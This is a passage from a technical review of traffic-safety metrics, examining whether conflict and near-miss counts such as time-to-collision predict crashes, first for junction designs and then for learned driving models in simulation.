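Jiao and colleagues use the same theory for a more modest purpose. Their learned spacing measure makes no estimate of crash frequency. A neural network, trained on ordinary driving, predicts the distribution of spacing S between two road users in given circumstances X. For an observed spacing s, the score is the logarithm to base 10 of

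n = ln 0.5 / ln P(S > s | X).

Here, n is the number of similar encounters in which s would have an even chance of being the smallest spacing. If one encounter in 1,000 has a spacing smaller than s, n is 693 and the score is 2.8.

The measure is based on the assumptions that potential collisions develop out of normal interactions and that, in the same circumstances, less space always means more risk. Its results support both assumptions for human drivers. The network recognised most crashes and near-crashes even though its training data contained none.

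### From red-light violations to crashes

Running red lights causes crashes. The Federal Highway Administration's study of collision warnings counts 1,032 fatal collisions in the United States in 2007 between a red-light runner and a vehicle crossing from the side. It puts injuries from red-light violations that year at about 100,000, a quarter of them incapacitating. These figures don't include the number of violations, so they can't show how many violations occur per crash, or whether a junction with twice the violation rate has twice the crashes.

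The arithmetic suggests that it often won't. For collisions with cross traffic,

crashes = violations × P(another vehicle is in the way) × P(neither driver avoids it).

In the earlier example of two crossing roads with 600 vehicles an hour each, about 21% of vehicles would collide if nobody reacted. At that rate, 1,000 violations would cause about 210 collisions, or about 10 if drivers avoided 95% of them. If all 1,000 violations happened in the first half second of red, while cross traffic was still waiting, there might be no collisions.

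The chance of avoiding the collision depends on both drivers. In earlier experiments described by the Federal Highway Administration, 64–90% of drivers who received a conspicuous warning slowed enough to avoid a hypothetical red-light runner. Drivers on the street get no such warning. The same study quotes an estimate that warnings could prevent 88% of these crashes, based on assumed percentages that the study calls arbitrary. If 80% of violators respond, and 40% of potential victims receive a warning and respond, then neither driver responds in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of cases, and a crash occurs.

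To draw any conclusion about crashes from red-light violations, an evaluator needs to know the violation rate, how long the light had been red at each violation, and how much cross traffic there was.

### When conflicts fall, do crashes fall?

The Federal Highway Administration also used SSAM to compare 11 pairs of junction designs. It had no before-and-after crash records, so it checked the results against earlier crash data and crash-prediction equations. The results were mixed, and some conflict totals were higher for the design expected to be safer.

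In one pair of designs, left turns either had their own green arrow or were made through gaps in oncoming traffic. The arrow has the better crash history. In heavy traffic, however, SSAM counted 22.4 conflicts per 100 vehicles with the arrow and 5.7 without it, so choosing by total conflicts alone would have meant rejecting the safer design. The arrow did reduce crossing conflicts, which are usually the most dangerous.

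The ranking of two designs could also reverse as traffic increased. In light traffic, a double roundabout had 22 conflicts an hour and a diamond interchange had 53. In heavy traffic, the roundabout had 773 and the interchange had 251. The design with fewer conflicts also often had more severe ones. The researchers concluded that they needed a single index combining frequency and severity, which they didn't have.

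Even making the simulated drivers more careful didn't reliably reduce the number of conflicts. Raising the smallest gap that drivers would accept from 4 s to 5 s reduced conflicts at only 37% of the 83 junctions. At one junction where a still longer gap increased conflicts, drivers waiting to turn formed queues, and those behind them changed lanes abruptly.

An earlier report from the U.S. Department of Transportation argued for a lower standard, in which simulated measures needn't match the number of crashes or conflicts at a particular junction as long as they rank designs in the same order as conflicts measured in the field. That's reasonable for choosing between designs, but agreement with field conflicts doesn't test whether the simulated measures predict crashes.

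All of this work changed the junction or the traffic and kept the simulated drivers much the same, whereas someone evaluating a driving model changes the driver and keeps the junction and traffic fixed. Much of the correlation between conflicts and crashes in the 83-junction study may exist because both rise with traffic. That part would disappear with traffic held constant, and the study can't show how much correlation would remain.

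### Whether the link holds for learned drivers

Gettman and Shelby define a conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide "without evasive action". The number of crashes therefore depends on how often conflicts occur and how often evasive action fails. Human drivers are good at evasive action. If one human conflict in 20,000 ends in a crash, a driving model that has half as many conflicts but crashes in one of every 2,000 would have five times as many crashes.

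Learned models differ in how often a low TTC coincides with a collision. In the ReactSim-Bench results of Zhang and colleagues, CTG had 0.65 collisions for every vehicle whose TTC fell below 0.5 s, VBD had 0.49 and MTR had 0.26. A close approach by a CTG vehicle was thus two and a half times as likely to coincide with a collision as one by an MTR vehicle. The TTC counts were still of some use, since they ranked the worst model last.

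A learned driver can also crash without a history of near misses. A person who follows too closely usually has many near misses before a crash, but a network that fails to detect a particular kind of vehicle may drive normally until it meets one, and then not brake at all. Suppose extrapolating from such a model's ordinary near misses gives 0.1 crashes per 10,000 encounters, but in one encounter in 1,000 the model doesn't respond to the other vehicle and hits it. The true number is about 10 per 10,000. No extreme value method would predict these extra crashes from the near misses, because they aren't part of the tail of the near-miss distribution.

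Such failures also repeat because every copy of a network has the same weaknesses, whereas one tired driver's lapse doesn't make the next driver more likely to have one. Nearly all of IntTrajSim's red-light violations occurred on the westbound approach, so a test that left out that approach would have recorded almost none.

The motorway test by Yan and colleagues is the closest to direct evidence, because a network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car under test. It shows that lane-based TTC can miss danger to a learned driver. But the test used only one model, so it can't show whether models with more near misses have more crashes. The researchers also made the surrounding traffic adversarial to obtain the 50 crashes, so the ratio of crashes to safe trips isn't meaningful.

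Evaluators can test the link themselves, because simulated crashes require only computing time. They can run several versions of a model until each has had a fair number of collisions, then check whether the versions with more TTC events also collide more. They can also check whether the vehicle braked or steered before each collision. If the vehicle didn't react before many of them, a low near-miss count is poor evidence that the model is safe.
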